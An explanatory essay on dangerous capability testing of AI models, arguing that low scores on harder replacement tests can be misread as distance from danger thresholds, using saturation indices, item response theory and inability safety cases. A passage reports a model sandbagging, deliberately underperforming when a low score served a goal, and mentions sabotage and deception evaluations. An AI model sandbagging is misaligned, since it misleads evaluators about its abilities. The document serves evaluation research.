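# Why low scores on a new, harder dangerous capability test can be mistaken for safety

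## What are danger thresholds, and why are the tests for them replaced?

AI developers and government institutes test new AI models for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. When the best models solve nearly everything in one of these tests, evaluators replace it with a harder one, and the same models fail most of it. The models haven't changed, but some readers conclude from the low scores that they are far from dangerous again.

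There is no established technical term for the mistake of reading low scores on a new, harder dangerous capability test as a sign of safety. The mistake matters because developers base expensive decisions on the results. A *dangerous capability test* is a set of tasks (also called a suite) that measures whether a model could help cause severe harm. Developers use these tests to find out whether a model has reached a *danger threshold*, a level of ability at which, under the developer's own policy, a model is considered capable of enabling severe harm and in need of stronger safeguards. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer may have to delay its release or halt training.

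### The thresholds of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, follows the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which calls for "Critical Capability Levels" in areas such as hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research. To set a level, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines the level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so. Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds a lower tier of "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks that are significant but not severe.

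A model could cross a Critical Capability Level between one full assessment and the next, so Google also sets *alert thresholds*, which are lower marks that warn that a model may be near that level. They may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the level itself and draws up a response plan, which usually centres on safeguards. If Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model still distant from the level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the alert came too early. But if Google's judgement rests on a low score in a harder test, whether the update is justified depends largely on how well that score reflects the model's capabilities.

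OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger thresholds for each area of ability it tracks. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a model needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" threshold brings a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and needs safeguards while it is still in development. In hacking, a model is at High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is at Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

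This version of the framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the framework would change, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. In September, OpenAI still applied the old definition of Critical to a new model. By November, it was describing new procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), including a safety review before a model advances from one stage of development to the next.

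Anthropic also defines its thresholds by what people could do with a model. The lowest weapons threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A higher threshold covers systems that could replace the few hundred specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to novel weapons of that kind. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it asks developers for a reasoned case for safety instead of a pass mark. One threshold does contain a number, but it refers to the pace of progress at a company and not to a test score. That threshold is AI progress at double its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing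 much of the research.

### From a score to a threshold

Danger thresholds describe real-world events, such as an amateur producing a weapon or a model breaking into a hardened system unaided. Developers mostly cannot stage those events, so they give the model tasks that resemble parts of them and count how many it solves. Someone then has to judge which count corresponds to the threshold, and can set it too high or too low.

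OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance which suggest that a model may have reached High or Critical. Slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or probing by outside experts, can then check these results. An internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. If no automated test crosses its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action. Yet OpenAI also regards any single round of *elicitation* (the effort made to draw out a model's full ability, through tools, prompts, attempts and computing power) as a lower bound on what the model can do, so a low score that ends the inquiry may understate the model's ability.

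A test score may not settle whether a model has reached a danger threshold, as OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra shows. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was rated High for hacking. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. Three and a half weeks later, in September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached Critical.

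Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. That score could not show whether Astra had reached the threshold, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws. OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers during training. So the company built a newer version from 20 severe, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it then found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both. The unreported flaws and the expert-led attacks are the evidence closest to the wording of the threshold, and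 neither is a test score.

### Saturation

A perfect score like Astra's doesn't show how much harder a test the model could have passed. A test is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) count a test as saturated if the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If the scores are alike but far below that ceiling, they call the test stagnated.

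To measure this they take the best score on a test, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide the difference by its margin of statistical noise:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

Here n is the number of questions. The formula uses its square root so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top five models' scores get closer together. Suppose the best model gets 95% on a 400-question test. If the fifth-best model gets 80%, the index is about 0.11 (low), and if it gets 92%, the index is about 0.86 (high).

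Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 widely used text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation (0.7 or above) in 29 of them, including 14 at 0.9 or above. Saturation was somewhat more common among benchmarks more than five years old (54.5%) than among those from the past two years (42.9%), but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence. Tests with more questions were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated, since more questions mean less noise.

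Two cautions apply before anyone carries the figure of 29 over to dangerous capability tests. These were general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and the like, and the study did not set out to measure how quickly tests of hacking or weapons knowledge wear out. And the index registers only bunching. On the same 400 questions, five models scoring between 3% and 5% would get an index of 0.90, in the "very high" band, though they had solved almost nothing. Akhtar and colleagues are clear that bunching at a low level does not mean models have solved the task. (For a danger test this has an awkward consequence: a new test that every model fails may separate the models no better than the old test that every model passed.)

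The evidence for hacking tests is more anecdotal but supports the same conclusion. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said the company's AI agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. By the end of 2025, Armadin considered those benchmarks "totally saturated" and useless. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it has an interest in the old tests looking obsolete. But Slater did not claim that passing them showed a model was dangerous. He thinks the field is very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

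### What evaluators do with a saturated test

When a model fails a danger test, an evaluator can try to argue that it probably cannot cause the real harm either. Once models pass, the evaluator can no longer make that argument. But a pass does not prove that a model has reached the danger threshold, because the test's tasks may be much easier than causing the real harm.

One response is to build a harder test, as Google DeepMind did with the hacking tests it gave its model Gemini 3 Pro. Akhtar and colleagues recommend planning for this from the start, with written criteria for when to revise, expand or retire a benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replacing a related kind of test, which measures how safely a model responds to difficult requests. The earlier tests had become relatively saturated, so OpenAI made new ones around conversations that its existing models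 still handled imperfectly. Scores on a test made that way will almost inevitably start out low. OpenAI says the tests are deliberately difficult and warns that scores from earlier reports are generally not directly comparable. Developers have every reason to add such a warning to a test of safe behaviour, where a low score looks bad, but less incentive to add one to a dangerous capability test, where a low score looks good.

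Evaluators can also drop the test. OpenAI dropped two of its tests for prompt injection, an attack that slips hostile instructions into what a model reads, because recent models had saturated them. Dropping a test leaves no new score to misread, but evaluators lose a way to compare new models with old ones. They can instead rely on expert judgment, as OpenAI did in part with Astra. This brings the evidence closer to the real harm, but the work is slower and outsiders will find the verdict harder to check.

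The misreading arises mainly when a harder test replaces an old one, because readers are likely to compare the new score with the old one. They can then easily confuse *headroom*, the gap between a model's score and the maximum score, with *distance to the threshold*, which is how much more capable the model would have to become to reach the danger threshold. Evaluators can increase the headroom by choosing harder tasks, since a score depends on the tasks' difficulty as well as the model's ability, but this doesn't change the distance to the threshold.

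Suppose a garden gate opens onto a busy road. The latch is 110 cm above the ground, and a parent wants to know whether a small child can reach it. The parent pencils five marks on a wall, from 50 to 90 cm, and the child touches all of them. The parent then draws five new marks, from 120 to 160 cm, and the child touches none. Headroom has gone from zero to the whole test, although the child's reach hasn't changed. A child who can reach 95 cm would produce these results, but so would a child who can reach 115 cm and can therefore already open the gate.

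## Why does the score fall when the model has not changed?

An AI model may solve a task in one attempt and fail it in the next, so evaluators have to work with chances of success. Psychologists developed *item response theory* to deal with the same problem in people who sit exams. The theory puts test-takers and tasks on one scale, much as a child's reach and a mark on a wall can both be measured as heights. A test-taker's position on the scale is their *ability*, a task's position is its *difficulty*, and the chance of success depends on the gap between the two.

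### The formula

The simplest version of the theory, known as the one-parameter or Rasch model, is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one point higher, 88% at two points and 95% at three. It falls to 27% if its ability is one point lower, 12% at two points and 5% at three. So one more point of ability adds 23 percentage points for a model that starts level with the task, but only 7 for one that starts two points above it or three points below.

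*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that the choice of scale is arbitrary, so the numbers on it mean nothing by themselves. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions the same. Only the differences between numbers matter, such as a model's distance from a danger threshold.

Researchers usually estimate a task's difficulty from test results. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that a task's failure rate isn't enough, because it also matters how capable the failing models are. A task that ten weak models fail may be easier than one that five strong models fail. Sun, Yu and colleagues therefore use the results of many models on many tasks to estimate all the abilities and difficulties together. They did this for 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, medicine and other fields, usually with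 12 models ranging from very small to very large.

### An invented example

Take a model with an ability of 2 and a danger threshold at 3. Every task in the old test has difficulty 0. The model solves most of them, so the evaluator switches to a new test in which every task has difficulty 5. The formula gives these scores:

| | Old test (difficulty 0) | New test (difficulty 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The model (ability 2) | 88% | 5% |
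| A model at the threshold (ability 3) | 95% | 12% |
| A model past the threshold (ability 4) | 98% | 27% |

The model's score falls from 88% to 5%, so its headroom grows from 12 to 95 percentage points. Its distance to the threshold is 1 on both tests.

Now suppose the developer improves the model until it reaches the threshold. Its score on the new test rises from 5% to 12%. Anyone who thinks of 100% as the danger mark will see a model that still fails almost nine tasks in ten. Even at ability 4, one point past the threshold, the model fails nearly three quarters of the tasks.

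The new test is also no better than the old one at distinguishing the original model from one at the threshold. The two models' scores are 7 percentage points apart on both tests, because the old tasks are too easy and the new ones are too hard by the same amount. If the evaluator had chosen tasks of difficulty 3, the three models would have scored 27%, 50% and 73%. A task is most informative when its difficulty matches the ability the evaluator wants to measure. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) uses this principle to calculate how precise a benchmark is at each level of ability. An evaluator who only wants to avoid saturation can easily choose tasks that are too hard.

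Small tests make this worse. If the new test has 20 tasks, the original model will solve one on average, and a model at the threshold will solve two or three. But about 29% of the time, a model at the threshold would by chance solve one task or none, and its score would look just like the original model's.

We can recover the distance from the scores by using odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). On the old test the odds are about 7.4 for the model and 20.1 for a model at the threshold. On the new test they are about 0.050 and 0.135. On both tests the second figure is 2.72 times the first, and the distance is the natural logarithm of that ratio, which is 1. This calculation requires the *score at the threshold*, the score that a model at the danger threshold would get on the test. Without it, a score of 5% is compatible with almost any distance. If the threshold were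 at 7 instead of 3, a model at the threshold would score 88% on the new test, and the same 5% would mean a distance of 5.

### Mixed tests and a real drop

Real tests contain tasks of many difficulties, and the score is the average chance of success across them. The score therefore depends on how the tasks are spread along the difficulty scale. Sun and colleagues compared each of their 25 benchmarks with an even spread from the easiest task to the hardest. In ten of them, tasks would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of that range to be evenly spread.

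They also looked for gaps, which are ranges of difficulty with few or no tasks. A model can improve a great deal on problems of a certain difficulty with hardly any change in its score if the test has no problems there. Sun and colleagues proved that an improvement confined to a band of difficulty no wider than a test's largest gap can go undetected no matter how often the evaluator repeats the test. A dangerous capability test with many easy tasks, many very hard ones and none near the threshold could therefore miss improvements near the threshold, where detecting them matters most.

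An ordinary benchmark shows how large the drop can be. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The company later switched to Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has harder tasks, and the same model at the same effort setting scored 52.0%. The model's score on the company's overall index fell from 66 to 53 after two revisions to the index.

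Under the formula, the score would fall from 91.4% to 52.0% if the tasks became about 2.3 points harder. This estimate is rough because the new version also changed the time limits, the instructions and the computer environments. But the model, Claude Fable 5.1, did not change, and it still shared first place on the revised index.

### Removing the tasks that models can solve

Test authors can lower scores by writing harder tasks or by removing every task that current models solve. The best-documented example of the second method is *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, science and the humanities. It isn't a dangerous capability test, and its rules excluded questions about weapons of mass destruction. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain that they built it because leading models were scoring over 90% on popular older tests.

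In the version published in *Nature*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they selected the questions. Its title is *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors had to test each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions had qualified. Human experts then reviewed these, and the organisers chose the final set.

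The organisers then tested the models on the finished exam. Of the four main models in the filter, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. DeepSeek R1, which wasn't part of the filter, scored 8.5% on the questions without images. The organisers say the low scores are "partially by design". They attribute the few correct answers to chance, since a model can fail a question once and get it right the next time.

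Removing the tasks a model has solved can sharply lower its score, even when no new tasks are added. Suppose the invented model, which has an ability of 2, takes a test with 50 tasks of difficulty 0 and 50 of difficulty 5. It scores about 46%. The evaluator then removes every task it solved, which leaves about 54 tasks, nearly all of them hard. On a second attempt, the model scores about 14%. A model at the threshold would have scored 54% on the full test and would score about 21% on the remaining tasks. The invented model's ability is still 1 below the threshold.

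*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) makes a similar split for research purposes, dividing existing benchmarks into tasks that the three strongest earlier models all solved and tasks that at least one of them failed. Those three models score 100% on the first group by construction and less on the second, so the choice of which group to report can make them look nearly perfect or quite limited.

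Humanity's Last Exam also presents the low scores as evidence of a "marked gap" between models and human experts. This claim has some support, since experts score around 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, on questions that the models mostly could not answer. But the questions were selected because models failed them, not because experts did, which makes the gap look wider than it would on a neutral sample of expert questions.

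The scores soon rose. About two weeks after the exam appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's deep research, an agent that can spend up to half an hour researching an answer, had reached 26.6%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record at 48.4%, according to Live Science. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis measured 59.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. Tools can raise scores further. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web digest of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution.

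These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis uses only the 2,158 questions without images and gives each model one attempt, according to its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. But the rise from 8% to 59% in about 20 months is far too large for such differences to explain. If all the questions are equally hard, the rise is equivalent to an increase in ability of about 2.8 points under the formula.

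The highest score a model can fairly reach may also be well below 100%. In a final check on a sample of the questions, the organisers estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer about 15.4% of the time. Disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, but the questions that models get wrong probably include some that even a perfect model would be marked wrong on.

The first scores were also hard to interpret because they were close to zero. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, which under the formula is a gap of 1.1 points, as large as the gap between 50% and 76%. But about a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so blind guessing could earn up to 5% of the marks. The organisers warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. This is a problem for a dangerous capability test, because the same small change could be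 noise or a model crossing the threshold.

### Linking tasks into long chains

A test can also become harder without any of its parts becoming harder. Many newer tests give a model one long job in place of several short ones, and award a point only if it completes the whole job. If the steps are independent and the model cannot correct its mistakes, its chance of finishing is its reliability per step multiplied by itself once for every step:

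chance of finishing = p^n

If a model has a chance p of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, its chance of finishing all n steps is pⁿ. With 32 steps, a model that gets 90% of single steps right will finish about 3% of the time, and one that gets 99% right will finish about 72% of the time. On a test of single steps, the two would be 9 percentage points apart.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps in a row a model can complete half the time. If the model gets each step right with probability p, the number is ln(0.5) / ln(p), or about 7 steps at 90% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% therefore looks small on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete chains about ten times as long.

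The invented model's score also falls, from 88% to about 2%, if the evaluator keeps the old tasks, all of difficulty 0, but links them into chains of 32. A model at the threshold scores 21% on this test, and a model one point past it scores 56%. The invented model's score is even lower here than on the test of difficulty 5, but scores climb much faster as ability increases, so a first score of 2% can be a poor guide to the next model's score.

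All-or-nothing marking can give the same model a much lower score on the same test. Artificial Analysis reports two figures for AutomationBench-AA, a test of office work across several business applications. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit. With all-or-nothing marking it scored 41.6%, the share of jobs in which it completed every objective without breaking any rules.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether long chains of steps are hard in themselves. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word at a time and had the models keep a running total. The models needed no outside knowledge or plan of their own, and all but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet by step 15, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

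Models could complete far more steps at a time when they were allowed to reason before answering. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four, while R1, the version trained to reason, completed more than 100. These results are from 2025 and newer models have since improved, but they show how quickly a very low score on long tasks can change. An evaluator who tested DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning would have measured the effect of the test method as much as the limits of the technology.

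### Replacing tasks that the model may have memorised

Part of the drop may also correct an old score that was too high. If the old test was contaminated, the model scored higher on it than its ability warranted, and fresh tasks remove that advantage.

Suppose a second invented model has an ability of only 1 but has memorised the answers to half the old test. It gets that half right and solves 73% of the rest, for a total of 87%. The first model, which has an ability of 2 and has memorised nothing, scores 88%. On the new test, which has a difficulty of 5, the second model scores 2% and the first scores 5%. The two models have similar scores on both tests, but the second model's ability is 2 points below the threshold and the first model's is only 1 point below. An evaluator could tell them apart by writing new tasks that are as easy as the old ones. The first model would score 88% again,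 and the second would fall to 73%.

The new result is reassuring here, because the second model is less capable than its old score suggested. But the model was never closer to the threshold than it is now. Only the part of the drop due to memorised answers corrects the earlier overestimate. The rest is because the new tasks are harder.

Test makers and AI developers take steps against memorisation. Humanity's Last Exam keeps some questions private to check for it, and lists models released after the exam separately because their developers had access to the public questions. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on the exam with tools, it blocked known web pages that discuss the exam and marked answers wrong if the model had looked them up there. Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of tests with private tasks or answers in its index to 40%, to make it harder for developers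 to game the results. OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench partly for the same reason.

However, memorised knowledge can still matter for dangerous capabilities. A model that has memorised how to attack a known flaw could help someone attack a computer whose owner hasn't fixed it. Such answers are weak evidence about a threshold that concerns unknown flaws, but may be good evidence about one that concerns help for beginners, so whether an evaluator should discount them depends on the threshold.

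### The limits of the formula

A score can fall while the distance stays the same under any formula in which models solve hard tasks less often than easy ones. But the exact figures depend on the formula and on simplifications that real tests often violate.

The formula gives each model a single ability, so a model that is better on one task should be better on all of them. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that two models with similar overall results may do well on different groups of questions. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both score 53 on Artificial Analysis's revised index, but Claude Fable 5.1 does better on scientific coding, and GPT-6 Astra leads by 59.1% to 52.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. In hacking, a model might be excellent at finding flaws and poor at moving through a large network. If the new test mostly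 measures the second skill and the danger comes from the first, a low score is weak evidence of how far the model is from the threshold.

The formula also assumes that all tasks are equally good at separating strong models from weak ones, a property called *discrimination*. The two-parameter version of the theory drops this assumption by multiplying the gap between ability and difficulty by a number for each task:

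chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

With a discrimination of 1, a model needs one more point of ability to go from 5% to 12% on the new test. With a discrimination of 2 it needs half a point, and with 0.5 it needs two. So an evaluator who knows the score at the threshold also needs to know how steeply scores rise with ability on that test. All-or-nothing chains are one reason they may rise steeply.

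*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that the theory also treats each task as a separate piece of evidence once a model's ability is known, and that this is doubtful for some AI benchmarks. If ten tasks in a hacking test involve the same unfamiliar program, a model that can't use the program will probably fail all ten, and the evaluator will count one piece of evidence ten times.

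Multiplying the success rates of a task's steps also assumes that the steps are independent, and researchers disagree about how far real tasks depart from that assumption. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that results from the evaluation organisation METR fitted fairly well with a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would take to do the task. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

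In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and accepted Gus Hamilton's analysis, in which the risk of failure falls as a task continues. This makes a large difference over long tasks. With a constant risk, an agent that completes 90% of tasks of a certain length would complete 3% of tasks 32 times as long. With the rate of decline Hamilton found for typical AI agents, it would complete about 43%.

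*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that such data cannot show the risk falling within a task. Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy and half are hard, and agents have a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance for a hard one. On average, 60% of agents get through the first hour. Most of these agents are working on easy tasks, so 75% of those that got through the first hour also get through the second. The hourly risk of failure seems to fall from 40% to 25%, although it is constant within every task.

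Zhao's solution is to run the same task more than once and see how often the results agree. In an older release of METR's data, this method gave evidence against a constant or falling risk for the five leading models, but it relied on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In a newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human working times. Sinha and colleagues had found a possible cause of rising risk in their own experiment. When they inserted mistakes into a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later, though models that reasoned before answering did not.

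If the risk of failure rises during a task, scores on long chains will start even lower than the simple arithmetic predicts, and if it falls, they will start higher. An evaluator therefore can't reliably calculate the score at the threshold on a long task from a model's success on short ones.

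## When does a low score on a harder test show real distance from danger?

Even if all this arithmetic is right, a low score can still be reassuring, because the old test may never have measured danger. Evaluators often start with a cheap, easy test as an early warning, then build one closer to the real harm once models pass it. If a model fails the more realistic test, that failure is better evidence about the harm than its earlier success was.

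Hacking tests fit this argument well. Many of the older ones are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a small program or server to find a hidden string. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that such puzzles test isolated skills along scripted paths and leave out the ability to plan and run a whole attack. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model averaged 88% on short network attack challenges and 11% on long scenarios that require planning and recovery from mistakes. The 11% is better evidence of how the model would do in a whole attack.

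However, a test's realism and its difficulty are different properties. OpenAI's simulated networks are more realistic than its puzzles but easier than a well-protected target, because nobody defends them and they lack the clutter of a network in daily use. A set of cryptography puzzles could be harder than most real break-ins but less realistic than those networks. A low score is reassuring only if the tasks are no harder than causing the harm itself.

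### Where the test sits

Suppose a criminal could shut down a water company's pumps over the internet. The attacker would have to enter the office network through an unfixed flaw, then cross to the pump controls. Nobody watches the network at night. To find out whether a model could do this unaided, an evaluator gives it a test, and the model fails.

If the test used a copy of the office network with the same unfixed flaw, and the model only had to get in, then its failure is good evidence of safety. A model would have to get into the office network before it could shut down the pumps from there, so passing the test is easier than causing the harm.

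An evaluator who wanted plenty of headroom might build a copy of a bank's network, with no known flaws and a team of defenders on duty. A model could fail against the bank every time and still shut down the water company's pumps, because the water company has a known flaw and no defenders. The second set of marks on the garden wall had the same defect, since they started at 120 cm and the latch was at 110 cm.

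The evaluator might also have used 20 prize puzzles from a hacking competition. These are hard for people, but nobody has checked whether solving them takes more skill than breaking into the water company, less skill, or a different skill. If the model fails, the evaluator learns little about how far it is from the threshold.

Real tests often have this last problem. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* points it out in the biology tests that OpenAI gave an earlier model, o3. The model did well on all four tests and matched or beat the experts on three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It did not explain how it got from the scores to that conclusion, and without that explanation, low scores would have been just as hard to interpret.

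The invented scale from the previous section, with the danger threshold at 3, shows how much the placement matters. The last column gives the number of failures in a row that a model at the threshold would produce less than 5% of the time, assuming the tasks are independent.

| Difficulty of the tasks | Score of a model at the threshold | Chance that it fails ten out of ten | Failures in a row needed to rule it out |
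|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (below the threshold) | 88% | under 1 in a billion | 2 |
| 3 (at the threshold) | 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 5 (above the threshold) | 12% | 28% | 24 |

A clean result supports safety only to the extent that a dangerous model would have been less likely to produce it. Kaur (2026) works out this general rule for many kinds of safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. On ten tasks of difficulty 3, a much weaker model, of ability 0, is about 630 times as likely to fail them all as a model at the threshold. On ten tasks of difficulty 5, it is only about 3.3 times as likely, because both models fail nearly every task.

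Kaur gives the example of a procedure for provoking harmful behaviour. If it works 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 10% of the time on a safe one, a single failure makes the odds that the model is dangerous nine times lower. If it works 90% of the time on both, a failure doesn't change the odds. A high success rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the procedure's failures are evidence of safety.

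### The rule-out argument

The copy of the office network is a *rule-out test*, one that any model able to cause the harm would have to pass. Researchers call the reasoning behind it an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents one for hacking as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, says developers make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

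The template starts with a list of ways the harm could happen, each with an attacker, a method and a target. The developer tests at least the easiest of these, reasoning that a model that can't help with the simplest attack is unlikely to help with a harder one. The developer then turns each attack into tasks and sets a score that the model must stay below.

In the worked example, the attacker is a person with some technical background but no security expertise, looking for flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model doesn't raise this person's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. To set the score, evaluators need to know, ideally from experiments, how well such attackers and apprentices do on the tasks without the model. Goemans and colleagues admit that volunteers in a study may not have the motives or constraints of real attackers.

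*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines what has to be true for such an argument to work. The first premise is that the tasks are necessary for the harm. If an attacker or a model can get around a task, failing it proves little. OpenAI tried to show necessity by studying past hacking incidents that caused severe harm. Each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI uses one test for each skill, and considers excellent results on all three necessary but not sufficient for its High threshold.

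Past incidents are a sensible basis for a rule-out test, but they mainly show how human attackers work. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the premise that causing harm requires the tested skills when the danger is a person misusing a model. They see no clear way to justify it for a model acting on its own, which might cause harm in a way that no human would try and that doesn't require those skills.

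The tests also have to cover every route to the harm. Evaluators must therefore be at least as good at thinking of attacks as the attackers are, which is hard if the attacker is a state. Goemans and colleagues don't claim to test for entirely new kinds of attack. They propose that developers watch for these after release and withdraw the model if necessary, but they point out that the harm could come faster than anyone can respond and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

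The third premise is strong elicitation. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until they find no more avoidable failures and further effort brings little gain. *Safety Cases (2024)* describes a stricter standard, in which the model must still fail after training on the tasks themselves, for example with human demonstrations. The model must also stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.

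Elicitation can also fail because a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. By March 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking's accuracy fell by 6 percentage points when it had an explicit goal that a low score would serve. Apollo found no sandbagging without such a goal, so this is a reason to check for it but not to distrust every low score.

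Researchers disagree about how much of the argument is sound. Barnett and Thiergart say regulators should halt development if a developer can't justify the premises. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions (2026)* reviews a worked safety case and finds "a strong case for removing the inability related branch" and relying on safeguards and oversight instead. One of its objections is that the human results were so noisy that the comparison between the model and people reversed on two of five tasks.

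AISI's more moderate view seems right. It considers the argument good for systems of low enough ability, but says confidence in it should fall as results approach the threshold. If a model fails tasks far easier than causing the harm, there is a wide margin for mistakes about necessity, coverage or elicitation. That margin may be gone by the time an evaluator replaces a saturated test with a harder one.

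### Duvenaud's objection

In his October 2024 talk *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud argued that a few failed tasks can't convincingly show that a model is generally incapable of harm. He had been developing tests with a team at Anthropic. He said it is easy to invent a task that would be frightening if a model passed it, such as guessing your password by looking at you, but people who can't do that may still be dangerous.

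He also pointed out that the same task can be trivial or impossible depending on how the evaluator sets it up. A model may easily mislead a novice who trusts it, or someone who cares little about the question, and fail completely with an expert. Nobody knows which kind of person a real attack would have to fool, so an evaluator can set the test's difficulty above or below the threshold without noticing.

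Duvenaud's team had even more trouble specifying dangerous combinations of skills, such as a certain level of hacking with certain levels of planning and social engineering, and couldn't defend the ones it tried. After months of work, it settled on four tests of sabotage and deception in more realistic settings. The team used statistics from small interactions to simulate hundreds of thousands of such interactions, about a year's use, and worked backwards to possible thresholds. Duvenaud considered this an improvement but said it still didn't settle where the thresholds should be.

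His objection is convincing against inferring general inability from a handful of impressive failures, but less so against a narrower claim. If every version of a particular attack requires a certain step, and a model reliably fails an easy version of that step despite strong elicitation, one task may be enough to rule out that attack. Covering other attacks requires more tasks.

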